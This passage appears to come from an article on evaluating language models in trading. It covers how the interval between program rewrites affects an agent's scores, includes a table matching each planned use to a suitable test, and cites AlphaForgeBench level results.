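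When *k* is small, the agent rewrites its program often, so it can respond to news and changes in an opponent's style, but its score again depends on many separate calls to the model. Each program is still readable and repeatable, but the decision to replace it is as hard to explain as any other action. Testers can therefore learn more by running the same agent with several values of *k* than by testing only a single program or only individual actions. If a trading agent does equally well when it rewrites its program daily and once a year, reacting to events didn't improve its results in that market. If it does much better with daily rewrites, a score from a single program would underestimate the agent.

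### Choosing a test for a purpose

Which score counts as evidence depends on what people plan to do with the model:

| Planned use | Relevant test |
|---|---|
| Analysts check the model's strategies and run them | Generated code, scored for faithfulness to the request and for results on new prices |
| The model makes each decision itself | Direct action with the same information and limits as in real use, repeated several times |
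| The model acts and can also run code | The complete agent with its tools, and again without them to see what they contribute |
| The model turns written rules into a simulator | The accuracy of the simulator, measured separately from the strength of the search algorithm |

Testing what a model understands requires a careful choice of task as well as format. A program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, or one that buys when the RSI is below 30, is weak evidence of understanding because both are so well known. At level 1 of *AlphaForgeBench*, where the query contains every rule, DeepSeek V3.2 had the best Sharpe ratio, but at level 3, where models design the strategy, it had the worst. The level 3 scores are therefore more useful to a bank that wants new trading ideas, while a bank that wants its analysts' rules turned into code needs to know whether the programs follow those rules.
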